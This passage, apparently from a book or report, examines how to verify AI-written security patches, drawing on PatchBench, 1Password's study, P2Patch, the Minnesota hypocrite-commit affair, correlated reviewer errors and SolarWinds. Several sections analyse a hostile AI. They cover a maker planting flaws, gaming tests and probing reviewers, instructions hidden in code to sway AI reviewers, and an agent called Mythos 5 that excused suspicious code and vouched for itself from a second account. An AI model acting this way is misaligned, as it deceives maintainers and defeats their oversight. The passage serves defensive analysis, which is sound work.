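The fullest test of AI patching so far is *PATCHBENCH*, by Shen, Li and colleagues at the University of Maryland (2026). They began with SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 C and C++ repair tasks, which accepts any patch that stops the supplied proof of concept. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passed 97.3 per cent of these tasks using GPT-5.6 Sol.

The team had two reasons to doubt that score. First, the flaws were old and public, so the models might have seen the fixes in training. On average, 25 per cent of the patches from three agents were nearly identical to the developers' own. This makes the score hard to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the models remembered the fixes, since there are few ways to write a simple length check. Second, the agents tended to change the code the crash report pointed to. In 92 of the tasks the developers had fixed the flaw somewhere else,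 yet 64 per cent of Codex's patches for those tasks changed a function named in the report and still passed.

One such task involves mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler produces simple instructions that a virtual machine carries out. The compiler puts up to 14 arguments (the values given to a function) in separate slots, but packs 15 or more into a single array. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine which form was used.

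One kind of assignment adds two values to the arguments that the programmer listed, so the compiler should start packing the values into an array at 13 listed arguments. One line of the compiler used 14 instead, so with exactly 13 listed arguments, the compiler left 15 loose values. The virtual machine interpreted the count of 15 as a sign that the values were packed, so it treated the first loose value as an array's address and read memory outside the permitted area.

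The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash had occurred, that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still produced malformed instructions. The agent had protected only one of several routines that read them, so a similar assignment to a different type of data still caused the illegal read. If the first loose value was itself an array, it passed the new check, and the virtual machine treated its contents as the whole set of arguments. The program then gave a wrong answer with no error message.

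PatchBench uses 213 flaws, from 32 projects, that the developers had fixed outside the functions named in the crash report. The team moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorised patch would no longer fit. Near-copies of the developers' patches then almost disappeared from the agents' work. To produce a trusted reference version of each program, the team also examined every official fix by hand, because some changes labelled as security fixes did not remove the cause and many contained unrelated edits.

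The team then ran two sets of checks on each patch. For the security check, they fuzzed the vulnerable program for ten minutes with a tool that stays close to the path of the original proof of concept, and for another ten with an ordinary fuzzer. They kept the inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not the reference version, and a patch passed only if none of these inputs crashed the patched program. The targeted tool found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with 4 for the ordinary fuzzer.

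The semantic check used inputs that crashed neither version. The patched program had to run on these inputs without memory errors and produce the same output as the reference version. It also had to pass every project test that the reference version passed.

The table gives the results for eight of the 11 agents. OpenHands is an open-source agent that works with many models.

| Agent and model | Stops the supplied input | Stops related inputs too | Passes every check |
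|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both of those models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

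Across all 11 agents, 83.1 per cent of patches stopped the supplied input but only 45.3 per cent passed every check, so a benchmark that replays only that input overstates success by a factor of 1.83. It also misranks the agents, with GPT-5 fourth on the supplied input but eighth overall. Every agent failed on the same 67 tasks, 31 per cent of the total. Raising Codex's spending limit from 5 to 15 dollars a task lifted its score only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent, and raising it to 25 dollars brought no further gain.

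Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the supplied input but failed another check. In 41 of them, it had added a check at the point of the crash, as the agent did in mruby. Other agents broke the program while making it safe. Claude Code prevented an overflow in assimp, a library for 3D models, but changed the number of faces in the resulting shapes. Buttercup prevented an overflow in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracted information about encrypted connections. Patches rarely introduced new memory errors. Most of the damage to ordinary behaviour was wrong output, which a tester who looks only for crashes will miss.

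Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held for programs that find and fix flaws automatically. Experts wrote 63 new flaws for the final so that models could not have memorised the fixes. According to a later study cited by Shen and colleagues, between 16 and 38 per cent of the patches for these flaws from Atlantis and Claude Code that passed every automatic check were still semantically wrong. On PatchBench, all three systems did worse than general-purpose agents with the same models, although Atlantis had four times the budget. Their designers had built in restrictions to help weaker models, such as a component of Atlantis that confines each patch to a single function.

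PatchBench probably understates how well these agents handle ordinary flaws, because the team deliberately chose flaws whose crash reports point to the wrong place. It also did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. However, a manual review found that about 7 per cent of the accepted Codex and Atlantis patches left part of the cause in place, which would lower Codex's score from 59.2 per cent to about 55. A maintainer fixing a new flaw also has no reference version to compare with, and so would accept some patches that failed PatchBench.

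### What a score depends on

Le and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method. They collected 112 old flaws from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, each with a test that the developers had added alongside their fix. The share of patches that stopped the proof of concept rose from 77.7 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 90.2 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7, and the share that passed the developers' test rose from 43.8 to 60.7 per cent. With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the proof of concept failed the developers' test. The projects' existing tests did little to distinguish good patches from bad ones, since roughly 95 per cent or more of each model's patches passed them.

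A model's score can depend heavily on how researchers set up the task. Telling Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project raised its proof-of-concept score on C and C++ flaws from 72 to 92 per cent, but its score on the developers' tests rose only from 28 to 36 per cent.

In some set-ups, agents could find an existing fix. One agent with web access fetched the official fix and followed it. Another searched the project's history, as a sensible programmer would, and found an earlier repair of the same problem. In a third case, the agent copied the official patch from a folder where the researchers had left it. Scoring could also fail a correct patch. For Fiber, a web framework, an agent wrote a correct patch and improved a test in a file that the developers had also changed. The scoring program then could not install the developers' test and recorded a failed patch.

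### 1Password's study of six difficult flaws

The most widely reported figures of 2026, including the "half" in the podcast title mentioned earlier, came from the password-manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the Exim mail server, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. The projects had disclosed all six between late March and mid-May 2026, so the fixes were probably not in the models' training data. The researchers chose only flaws whose official fixes had to change several files, functions or code paths.

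Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw, in three working modes and with nine prompts per flaw. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the right fix. The team discarded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch, which left 6,080. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the outcomes:

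- 26.0 per cent fixed the flaw cleanly.
- 20.1 per cent fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9 per cent left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

The clean share was 31 per cent with carefully vetted, correct guidance and 15 per cent with wrong guidance. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile because they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. Spring AI, for example, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, but the lasting fix was to replace the component with a restricted version.

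In September Trail of Bits called the benchmark misleading. Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises the firm's objections: some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test the work, and the researchers used the models' default reasoning settings instead of the highest. After excluding cases where an agent seemed to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 per cent) blocked the supplied exploit.

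Both sides have interests at stake. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, and the 1Password paper criticises two patches from that program. According to Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, everyone who wrote the 1Password paper had come to the company from Trail of Bits.

The 86 per cent and 26 per cent figures are compatible because they measure different things. Checking whether a patch blocks the supplied exploit is the same test as replaying the proof of concept. The faulty mruby patch would pass it, as would a patch that rejected only a name made of 200 As. Trail of Bits acknowledged that blocking an exploit is not a full repair. PatchBench used no misleading prompts and still found a comparable drop, from 97 per cent to less than 60, with more careful checks.

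The objection to the prompts is fair if the question is how well these models can patch. But maintainers do receive wrong bug reports, so it is useful to know that wrong guidance halves the success rate. By 1Password's figures, wrong guidance is not the main reason for the low overall score, since the clean share was only 31 per cent even with correct guidance. The ban on testing and the default settings may have mattered more, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

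A more serious weakness is that Claude and ChatGPT graded their own and each other's patches. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, reports from the paper's later pages that these grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9 per cent of the time. The graders treated the official fix for the Linux flaw as correct, but it contained a bug that the kernel's maintainers repaired one change later. The models' patches repeated this bug 248 times, and the graders caught it 24 times. For the Chrome flaw, about 40 per cent of the patches with the right overall design moved the problem to another function, and the graders passed many of these as clean.

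These errors would make the true clean rate lower than 26 per cent, whereas the problems Trail of Bits complains about would make it higher. The post's charge of disinformation is hard to sustain because the researchers disclosed the errors themselves, though not in the paper's abstract. The post also quotes the original paper's fix rate with correct guidance as 65.0 per cent, far above the 31 per cent on 1Password's current page. Neither source explains the difference.

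Hussain adds that the paper overlooks Meta's benchmark and other earlier work when it claims there was very little, and that it describes comments from three industry colleagues as peer review.

In an October update, 1Password said it had meant to model conditions developers plausibly face, including default settings, cost limits and mistaken information, and accepted that these constraints might have held the agents back. It now wants to test whether stronger verification would change the results. It kept the 26 per cent figure and released all 6,480 patches, including the excluded ones, so others can regrade them. For now, the figure is a poor guide to AI patches in general, because it covers six hard flaws, tested under unfavourable conditions and graded unreliably.

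### Attacking the patch again

Human fixes can be incomplete too. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a folder, and a malicious archive could make it write files elsewhere. In 2016 its developers added a check that the destination began with the folder's name. But `files-old` also begins with `files`, so an archive being unpacked into `files` could still write to a neighbouring folder called `files-old`. Replaying the original attack would not have revealed this gap, which the developers closed in 2025.

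*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for such gaps before anyone accepts the patch. One AI agent writes a working exploit for the reported flaw, and another changes the program until the exploit fails. The attacking agent then tries to get past the new patch with a different exploit for the same weakness. If it succeeds, the final patch must block that exploit too. The cycle runs for up to four rounds.

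A separate program judges the agents' success by running each exploit and recording whether it worked, was blocked by the patched program, or gave an inconclusive result. Without the inconclusive category, a broken test set-up would look like a successful repair. The software also undoes any attempt by the attacking agent to weaken the program being patched, or by the patching agent to alter the exploits.

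In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original exploit, finding 68 bypasses in all. The success rate did not fall in later rounds, though few runs got that far, and four runs were still producing new bypasses when they reached the limit. The researchers did not automatically check that each bypass was different in kind from earlier ones, so at most 41 per cent of runs produced a distinct attack.

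The team tested the final patches with attacks that people had written by hand and that neither agent had seen. The official fixes block 324 of these attacks. Another 66, which affect 40 of the 101 flaws, get past the official fixes.

| Average share of unseen attacks blocked | Single attempt by one agent | With a working exploit to block | With repeated attacks as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
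| Attacks the official fix misses | 42.1% | 47.1% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from attacking the patch again. Supplying one working exploit had an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The extra work raised the average cost from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw. Most subjects showed no change on the attacks that the official fix blocks.

The main runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. With three models from other developers, the attacking agent succeeded in 31 to 47 per cent of runs. GLM 5.2 had the highest rate and also produced the best final patches. Since each model both wrote the patches and attacked them, a high rate may reflect a strong attacker as much as a weak patch.

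The 40 gaps in official fixes partly provide the comparison with human-written patches that 1Password's study lacks. They show that a patch can perform as well as the maintainers' own and still leave the flaw open. Later updates closed 14 of the bypasses, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

### Tests the maker has not seen

P2Patch keeps its final tests away from the agents because an agent can write a patch that passes a visible test without fixing the flaw. Le and colleagues incidentally measured this effect. When they showed Sonnet 4.0 the proof of concept for each Go flaw as readable source code, the share of patches that passed the proof of concept rose from 69.4 to 95.2 per cent. The share that passed the developers' tests, which the model had not seen, rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 per cent.

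Wu and colleagues published an audit of 33 such studies in November. They distinguish tests that influence a patch from tests kept for the final decision, and note that a test can move from one group to the other. A held-out test is independent only until the maker learns the result. If a maintainer reports that the patch failed and the maker revises it, passing the same test is then weaker evidence. A defender who expects several rounds of revision therefore needs to keep some tests in reserve.

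Keeping a test secret does not help if it contains the same misunderstanding as the patch. An AI that misreads a bug report may write a wrong patch and then a test that confirms it. In one experiment covered by the audit, 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed AI-generated tests (21.8 per cent) failed tests that the researchers had withheld. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33.0 per cent). After the models revised their patches using the generated tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the withheld tests rose to 25.5 and 35.9 per cent respectively. Both models are old, so the rates for newer models may differ, but the way an error carries over from patch to test does not depend on the model's age.

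The program that runs the tests also has to be independent of the patched code. In one early repair study, the test set-up for PHP flaws used the patched PHP interpreter to help check its own results, so a patch could pass by breaking the check.

More demanding tests can reject good patches. Another team in the audit compared 877 plausible patches with reference fixes and found suspicious differences in 260. The team examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51 because nobody had specified what the program should do. A separate team strengthened the tests for 500 repair tasks and found that, for 53 of them, its new tests required some peculiarity of the official fix. A defender who rejects every patch that behaves unexpectedly will sometimes leave a real flaw open for longer.

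### An erring maker and a deliberate one

If the AI that wrote a patch makes mistakes but isn't malicious, a patch that passes all of these tests is much less likely to be faulty. About 207 of Codex's PatchBench patches stopped the supplied input, and 126 of those also passed every other test. If the later rejections were all sound and the 7 per cent defect rate from the manual review holds for every accepted patch, about 90 of the 207 were defective (43 per cent), compared with only about 9 of the 126 (7 per cent). A maintainer without a reference version would do somewhat worse, but repeated attacks by a second agent could make up part of the difference.

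These results cannot be applied to an AI that intends harm. The agents in these studies were trying to pass, and no one had asked them to leave a flaw behind, so the 7 per cent is a rate of accidental flaws. Even if someone found a gap that a hostile AI had left on purpose, it might look just like the incomplete local check that accounted for half of Codex's failures.

Repeatedly attacking the patch is more promising here than testing it with random inputs, because an attacker that reads the patch can go straight to a suspicious line. But P2Patch used the same model to write the patch and to attack it, and a model that had planted a gap could leave it unreported. If the patch's maker may have planted a flaw deliberately, the attacking agent has to come from an independent source. Even then, failing to find a bypass shows only that one search with a limited budget found none. Only a proof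 can cover every possible input, and it covers only the property that someone has specified.

These tests also all start from the reported flaw, so they are unlikely to catch an unrelated change such as the loosened administrator login in patch D. Even comparing old and new behaviour would expose that change only if the inputs happened to include a login attempt that the program should refuse.

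## Whether a patch adds something harmful

A program can pass all the tests in the previous section and still contain a planted fault, because the tests only use inputs that somebody thought of, and a different input may trigger the fault. Fuzzing tries far more inputs, but it mainly detects crashes, so it can miss a backdoor that accepts a wrong password. Testers can also measure *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. If no test runs a line that the patch added, a reviewer should find out why the line is there. High coverage is only weak evidence that a patch is harmless, because a line that behaves well on one input can misbehave on another.

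Maintainers therefore also rely on *code review*, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it enters the project. A reviewer doesn't have to guess which input triggers a planted fault. The code that responds to that input must be in the change or in something the change brings into use, where a careful reviewer might see it.

### Reading an untrusted patch

A reviewer who distrusts the maker has to read every changed line, including tests, build scripts and settings, and find a reason for each. In patch D, the length check has an obvious reason and the looser administrator login has none. The reviewer has to confirm each reason from the code instead of relying on the maker's explanation, because a dishonest maker will have one ready. Jia Tan explained away the memory errors in xz, and the Mythos 5 agent called its suspicious code a leftover from private testing.

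A cautious maintainer refuses unrelated changes, even useful-looking ones, and asks the contributor to submit them separately. Refusing them takes less time than working out whether an odd edit is sabotage or tidying. Many projects don't follow this rule, and PatchBench found unrelated edits in many official security fixes. A cautious maintainer also refuses files that people cannot read, such as compiled programs and binary sample data, because the harmful part of the xz backdoor was in such files. If a test needs one, the contributor can supply a short script that generates it, and the reviewer can read the script.

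Patches should be small because reviewers have limited attention. Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. These developers knew they were looking for security flaws, whereas a maintainer reading a routine fix may not suspect any.

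The reviewer can also run the patched program on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and has no internet access, and record which files it opens, which other programs it starts and which addresses it tries to contact. Demir settled his doubts about the myNetwork pull request by running it in isolation. This method works well for detecting a dropper, which has to fetch or start something, but is much less effective for a fault triggered only by a rare condition. The xz backdoor, for example, worked only on certain Linux systems, so a test on any other system would not have revealed it.

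### The University of Minnesota study

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, would notice a harmful fix. They used two anonymous email accounts to submit small patches that appeared to repair minor problems, some of which would also have introduced a new fault. They called the harmful ones "hypocrite commits" (a *commit* is a recorded change to a project's code). Their paper claimed that this approach could defeat code review. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted it with scores in the top 5 per cent of submissions.

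In a statement the following May, the conference's programme committee said that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims (IEEE S&P, 2021). The committee counted five patches from the two accounts. One was unrelated to the study and sent by accident, and another was a valid fix, which the kernel developers accepted. The other three were faulty, and the developers accepted none of them, though not necessarily because anyone had noticed the faults. The committee also found the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading.

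The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board instead concluded from the same patches that the review process works, because developers had caught or ignored every incorrect change, according to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* (2021). Three patches are too few to show that either. Even with none accepted, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The board also counted ignored patches as evidence that review works, although a maintainer who ignores a patch has not found the fault in it.

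The ethical objections were stronger than the technical results. The researchers had deceived the developers, taken their time without consent, failed to debrief them and risked putting faults into critical software. After the experiment, the university's ethics board ruled that it was not human-subjects research, but the conference committee later concluded that the board had received too little detail. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the patches. Any test of vigilance faces this difficulty. The committee answered that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have produced evidence at least as good, with much less potential for harm. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, partly so that nobody would take it as a model.

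The dispute escalated in April 2021, when the same group sent the kernel developers five more patches from a later project. The university says the group sent these in good faith but concedes that they were poor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, suspected another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. Kernel developers then reviewed 435 earlier commits associated with the university. According to a reader's note in LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the board thanked 85 developers for this work.

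The audit is better evidence about code review than the experiment. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the developers found 349 commits correct and 39 incorrect and still in need of fixing. Later commits had already fixed another 25. The remaining 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group, or were removed at their author's request. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that all its patches from before August 2020 were honest attempts to repair bugs. If so, reviewers at one of the world's most closely watched projects accepted at least 64 mistaken changes out of 435, or about 15 per cent, from people who were not trying to hide anything. Not all of these mistakes were security flaws, and one university's bug-finding projects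 may not be typical. Still, a maker who wanted to hide a fault would presumably find it no harder to get one accepted.

The board told the university to have an experienced developer check its patches before submission, and warned that its patches would get a chilly reception until it did. This sanction works on an institution with a reputation to protect. It would not have stopped the original experiment, which used anonymous accounts, and an AI agent that can open a new account has even less to lose.

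### Three conditions for review by another AI

Maintainers cannot read everything that AI systems now write, so many projects have a second AI review the work of the first, expecting it to catch what the first hides. This works if the reviewer can recognise a harmful change, its errors are independent of those made by other reviewers and by the first AI, and the first AI cannot influence it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

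*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026) found that AI reviewers catch most deliberately harmful changes but often miss those that resemble the genuine fix. AI reviewers also object to sound code. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a small trial in which an AI reviewer raised issues with 8 of 15 changes that had already solved their task. Six of the eight were requests for more tests, and two concerned real or possible errors. When a second AI acted on the comments, it left most of the changes unharmed, but in one case it did more than the comment asked and broke working code. Fifteen tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens. A repair made in response to a review is new code from an untrusted AI, so somebody has to review it again.

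Models can also be inconsistent when grading their own work. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged ChatGPT's and Claude's grades because the two models differed systematically in how they graded themselves. Averaging evens out differences in strictness but doesn't reveal faults that neither model can detect.

### Whether two reviewers fail together

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful patches. The chance that both miss a given patch is the chance that one misses it, multiplied by the chance that the other misses it too, given that the first has:

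P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If their errors are independent, B is no more likely to miss a patch because A missed it. The chance that both miss a harmful patch is then 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent, so 10 out of 1,000 harmful patches get through. If the two reviewers have exactly the same blind spots, B misses everything that A misses. The chance is then 0.10 × 1, or 10 per cent, so 100 get through, and the second reviewer adds confidence without catching any more of them. Each reviewer's own miss rate is the same in both cases, so testing them separately cannot show which case applies.

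John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software safe by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. Students at two universities, working from the same specification without cooperating, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

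Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer on more than 99 per cent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed together. The programmers worked separately and did not copy each other, but they went wrong in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Sometimes they made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs.

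Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each had picked at random from the three wrong choices, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, which is a disadvantage for defenders. In the same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour the answers of models that resemble them.

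Yang and colleagues provide a more direct measurement than exam questions because they tested AI reviewers on code changes. The three reviewers left a working flaw in roughly 14, 11 and 9 per cent of 1,088 harmful changes. If those errors had been independent, about two changes would have got past all three, but 28 did. Part of the excess must come from changes that were hard for any reviewer, as Knight and Leveson found with programs.

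A second reviewer still helped. One from a different developer caught about two thirds of the changes that a Claude reviewer had missed, compared with the nine in ten expected if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. In the example above, about 33 of the 1,000 harmful patches would get past both reviewers, compared with 100 for a single reviewer and 10 for two independent ones.

All these figures come from a fixed collection of changes, and a hostile maker does not have to submit a typical one. If the maker can run the same reviewer in private, it can see what gets caught before submitting anything. A 10 per cent average miss rate is then a poor guide to whether the reviewer will miss the patch it submits. A defender can treat reviewers like held-out tests by keeping at least one undisclosed and limiting how many times a contributor may resubmit.

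### Keeping the maker away from the reviewer

A patch comes with text written by its maker, including comments, names and the description of the change, and any of it can contain instructions aimed at an AI reviewer. A defender can remove the description and comments before review, withhold the maker's account of its reasoning, and allow the reviewer only to report. These measures don't protect completely, because the remaining code still contains words, such as names, that can carry instructions. Removing the explanations also makes honest code harder to follow, so it is sensible to review the patch both with and without them and look into any disagreement.

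Reputation also influences reviews, and it affects people at least as much. A proposal by Reiter, Forrest, Weimer and others recommends that several reviewers judge machine-generated patches anonymously, using checklists of clearly defined terms. Under anonymous review, Jia Tan would not have benefited from two years of good work. Anonymity would also keep reviewers from learning that a contributor deserves extra suspicion, so somebody outside the review has to track who sent what. Keeping the reviewers separate from each other matters too, given that the Mythos 5 agent used a second account to vouch for its own code.

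### Whether people still need to read the code

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues for handing code review to machines. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, yet studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep errors in logic. An AI agent can examine the whole file, its history and its tests together, run the code, and apply the same effort at any hour. Monperrus also argues that when AI writes the code and people must approve it, the queue grows until approval becomes a formality, with reviewers accepting code that looks right and passes its tests because they have no time to check further.

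Much of this criticism of human review is persuasive, and the Minnesota audit supports it, but the argument for the replacement is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on a benchmark in which agents resolve more than 80 per cent of software issues. That benchmark counts a change as successful if it passes the project's tests, and PatchBench has shown how far such a score can exceed the share of correct repairs. Being good at writing code is also only indirect evidence that a model can find what another model has hidden in it.

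One objection Monperrus considers is that a model may approve the same kind of flaw it tends to write. The proposed remedies are specialised security models and a panel of different models that must all agree. The panel helps only as far as its models' errors differ. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a full defence against instructions hidden in the code under review. Another objection concerns accountability, since law and management both assume that a named person made the decision. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where somebody must answer for the result.

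That exception covers most of the patches that matter here. A security fix from an untrusted source is high-risk when the software handles logins or unpacks suspicious files. Monperrus would probably be right to let an agent approve a routine update from a trusted colleague. Anthropic has a commercial interest in promoting AI review, but it was more cautious in its comments to 1Password. It recommended that checks rely on running the code, not only on inspecting it, and that experts in the software remain the final reviewers at current model capabilities.

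### Reviewing a fix or writing one

Expert review may take as much effort as an AI-written patch saves. Mierczuk and colleagues argue, in a passage that Wheeler quotes, that judging a complex patch with confidence often requires at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If so, having an AI write the patch for a complex flaw spares the maintainer only the work of typing the code.

The claim is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' experience. 1Password puts the average cost of an attempted patch, including automated checks, at $2.11 for ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 for Claude Opus 4.8. Testing the claim would require the cost of confirming that the patch is right, which 1Password says these figures leave out.

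A simple model gives the review time below which reviewing AI patches is quicker than writing a fix. Suppose a confident review takes r hours, writing the fix takes w hours, and a share p of AI patches is correct. A maintainer who reviews fresh patches until one is correct will review 1/p of them on average, which takes r/p hours. Reviewing is quicker than writing only if r/w is less than p. At the 59 per cent success rate of the best agent on PatchBench, a review has to take less than about three fifths of the time needed to write the fix. At 1Password's 26 per cent, it has to take less than about a quarter. If a review takes as long as writing the fix, reviewing is never quicker.

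The model is too pessimistic about AI patches in some respects. Automated tests reject many bad patches before a person sees them, one demonstrated defect is enough to reject a patch, and a second patch for the same flaw takes less time to review because the maintainer already knows the code. The claim is false for simple flaws. For example, anyone who knows the program can check the length test in patch A in a minute or two.

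The comparison also assumes that the maintainer's own patch would be good. flyingpenguin points out that 1Password's paper describes human maintainers' first fixes for two projects, and that both were defective. One was the Linux fix with the bug that the graders missed. The other was for the web server freenginx, whose maintainers replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which let a user crash the server. Two cases are too few to generalize about human programmers, but they show that a maintainer's own fix also needs testing and a second reader.

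Writing the fix independently protects against a fault planted in someone else's patch, which can justify the extra hours even when r/w is favourable. The case for doing so is strongest when the defender has reason to suspect deliberate harm, the code runs with high privileges, or the reviewer cannot give a reason for every line. The maintainer can keep the AI's report and its proof of concept, which anyone can check by running it, and write a fix without looking at the AI's patch. Running both versions on the same inputs then takes little effort, and any difference points to a mistake or a planted fault in one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately and their programs still failed on the same inputs.

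The vulnerability report still comes from the untrusted AI. A working proof of concept shows that the flaw exists, but not that the report identifies its cause correctly. A maintainer who accepts a false diagnosis may, in good faith, patch the wrong part of the code.

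## Whether the shipped program matches the examined source

As patch E showed, a clean review of the source code proves nothing if users run a program built from different code. Reading the compiled program instead is rarely practical. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, explains that large programs are too complex and change too often for people to compare the source and compiled versions by hand. Comparing them automatically is also difficult, because compilers rearrange code to make it run faster. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, a talk about the Linux distribution Debian, says that nobody really knows how well compiled programs correspond to their source, not even the people who build them.

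### SolarWinds

Companies and government agencies use SolarWinds' Orion software to manage their networks. In December 2020 the security company FireEye, while investigating a breach of its own network, found a backdoor in Orion's official updates. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the intruders had entered SolarWinds' development systems on 4 September 2019 and soon began practising how to insert code into Orion.

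CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes a program on the build server that waited until the server began compiling Orion, replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. The intruders took care to avoid causing a build error, which would have led the developers to inspect the server. The malicious source was in place only during the build. A reviewer could have read every line in the company's code repository, or the server's own copy the next day, and found nothing wrong.

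The updates carried SolarWinds' valid digital signature. To sign a file, a company combines it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. The intruders had made their change before the signing, so the signature correctly showed customers that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had altered it on the way to them. A signature does not identify the source code behind a program, and the signer may not know what the program contains. If intruders also control the signing system, as The Hacker News (2021) reports happened here, the signature does not even show that the company chose to sign the file.

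SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers sent further malware to only a few hundred of them.

Signatures still protect against tampering during delivery if someone checks them. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 package managers, the tools programmers use to download software components, by simulating a compromised download site that served malicious versions of genuine packages. Signatures were available for 16 of the tools, but only the Go programming language's package manager checked them by default.

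The alternative is to compare *cryptographic hashes*. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number, and with a sound function nobody can in practice make two files with the same number. Many package managers store the expected hashes in a *lockfile* kept with the project. Of the 25 tools in Ryan's study, nine checked every download by default if a lockfile was present, two (Go's and vcpkg) did so even without a lockfile, and the other 14 needed extra steps or did not check at all. These results apply to default settings and one configuration of each tool. A lockfile protects only against substitution after the developer records the hash, so if the package was already malicious then, every later check will pass.

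### How a reproducible build works

A *reproducible build* produces a bit-for-bit identical program whenever the same source, tools and instructions are used. If SolarWinds had also compiled Orion reproducibly on a second, uncompromised machine, comparing the two programs would have revealed a difference even if nobody suspected the server. The company later redesigned its build system to produce the same software in separate environments and compare the results.

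The process has four steps.

1. **Fix the inputs.** The developers record the exact version of the source code, of the compiler and every other tool, and of the build instructions. Debian stores a list of the tools alongside each package it builds.
2. **Remove variation.** Ordinary builds differ even when nobody has interfered. Levsen's list of causes consists of timestamps (six times over), the names of the folders in which the build took place, and "all the rest". Developers can replace the current time with the date of the last change to the source, and put files in a fixed order.
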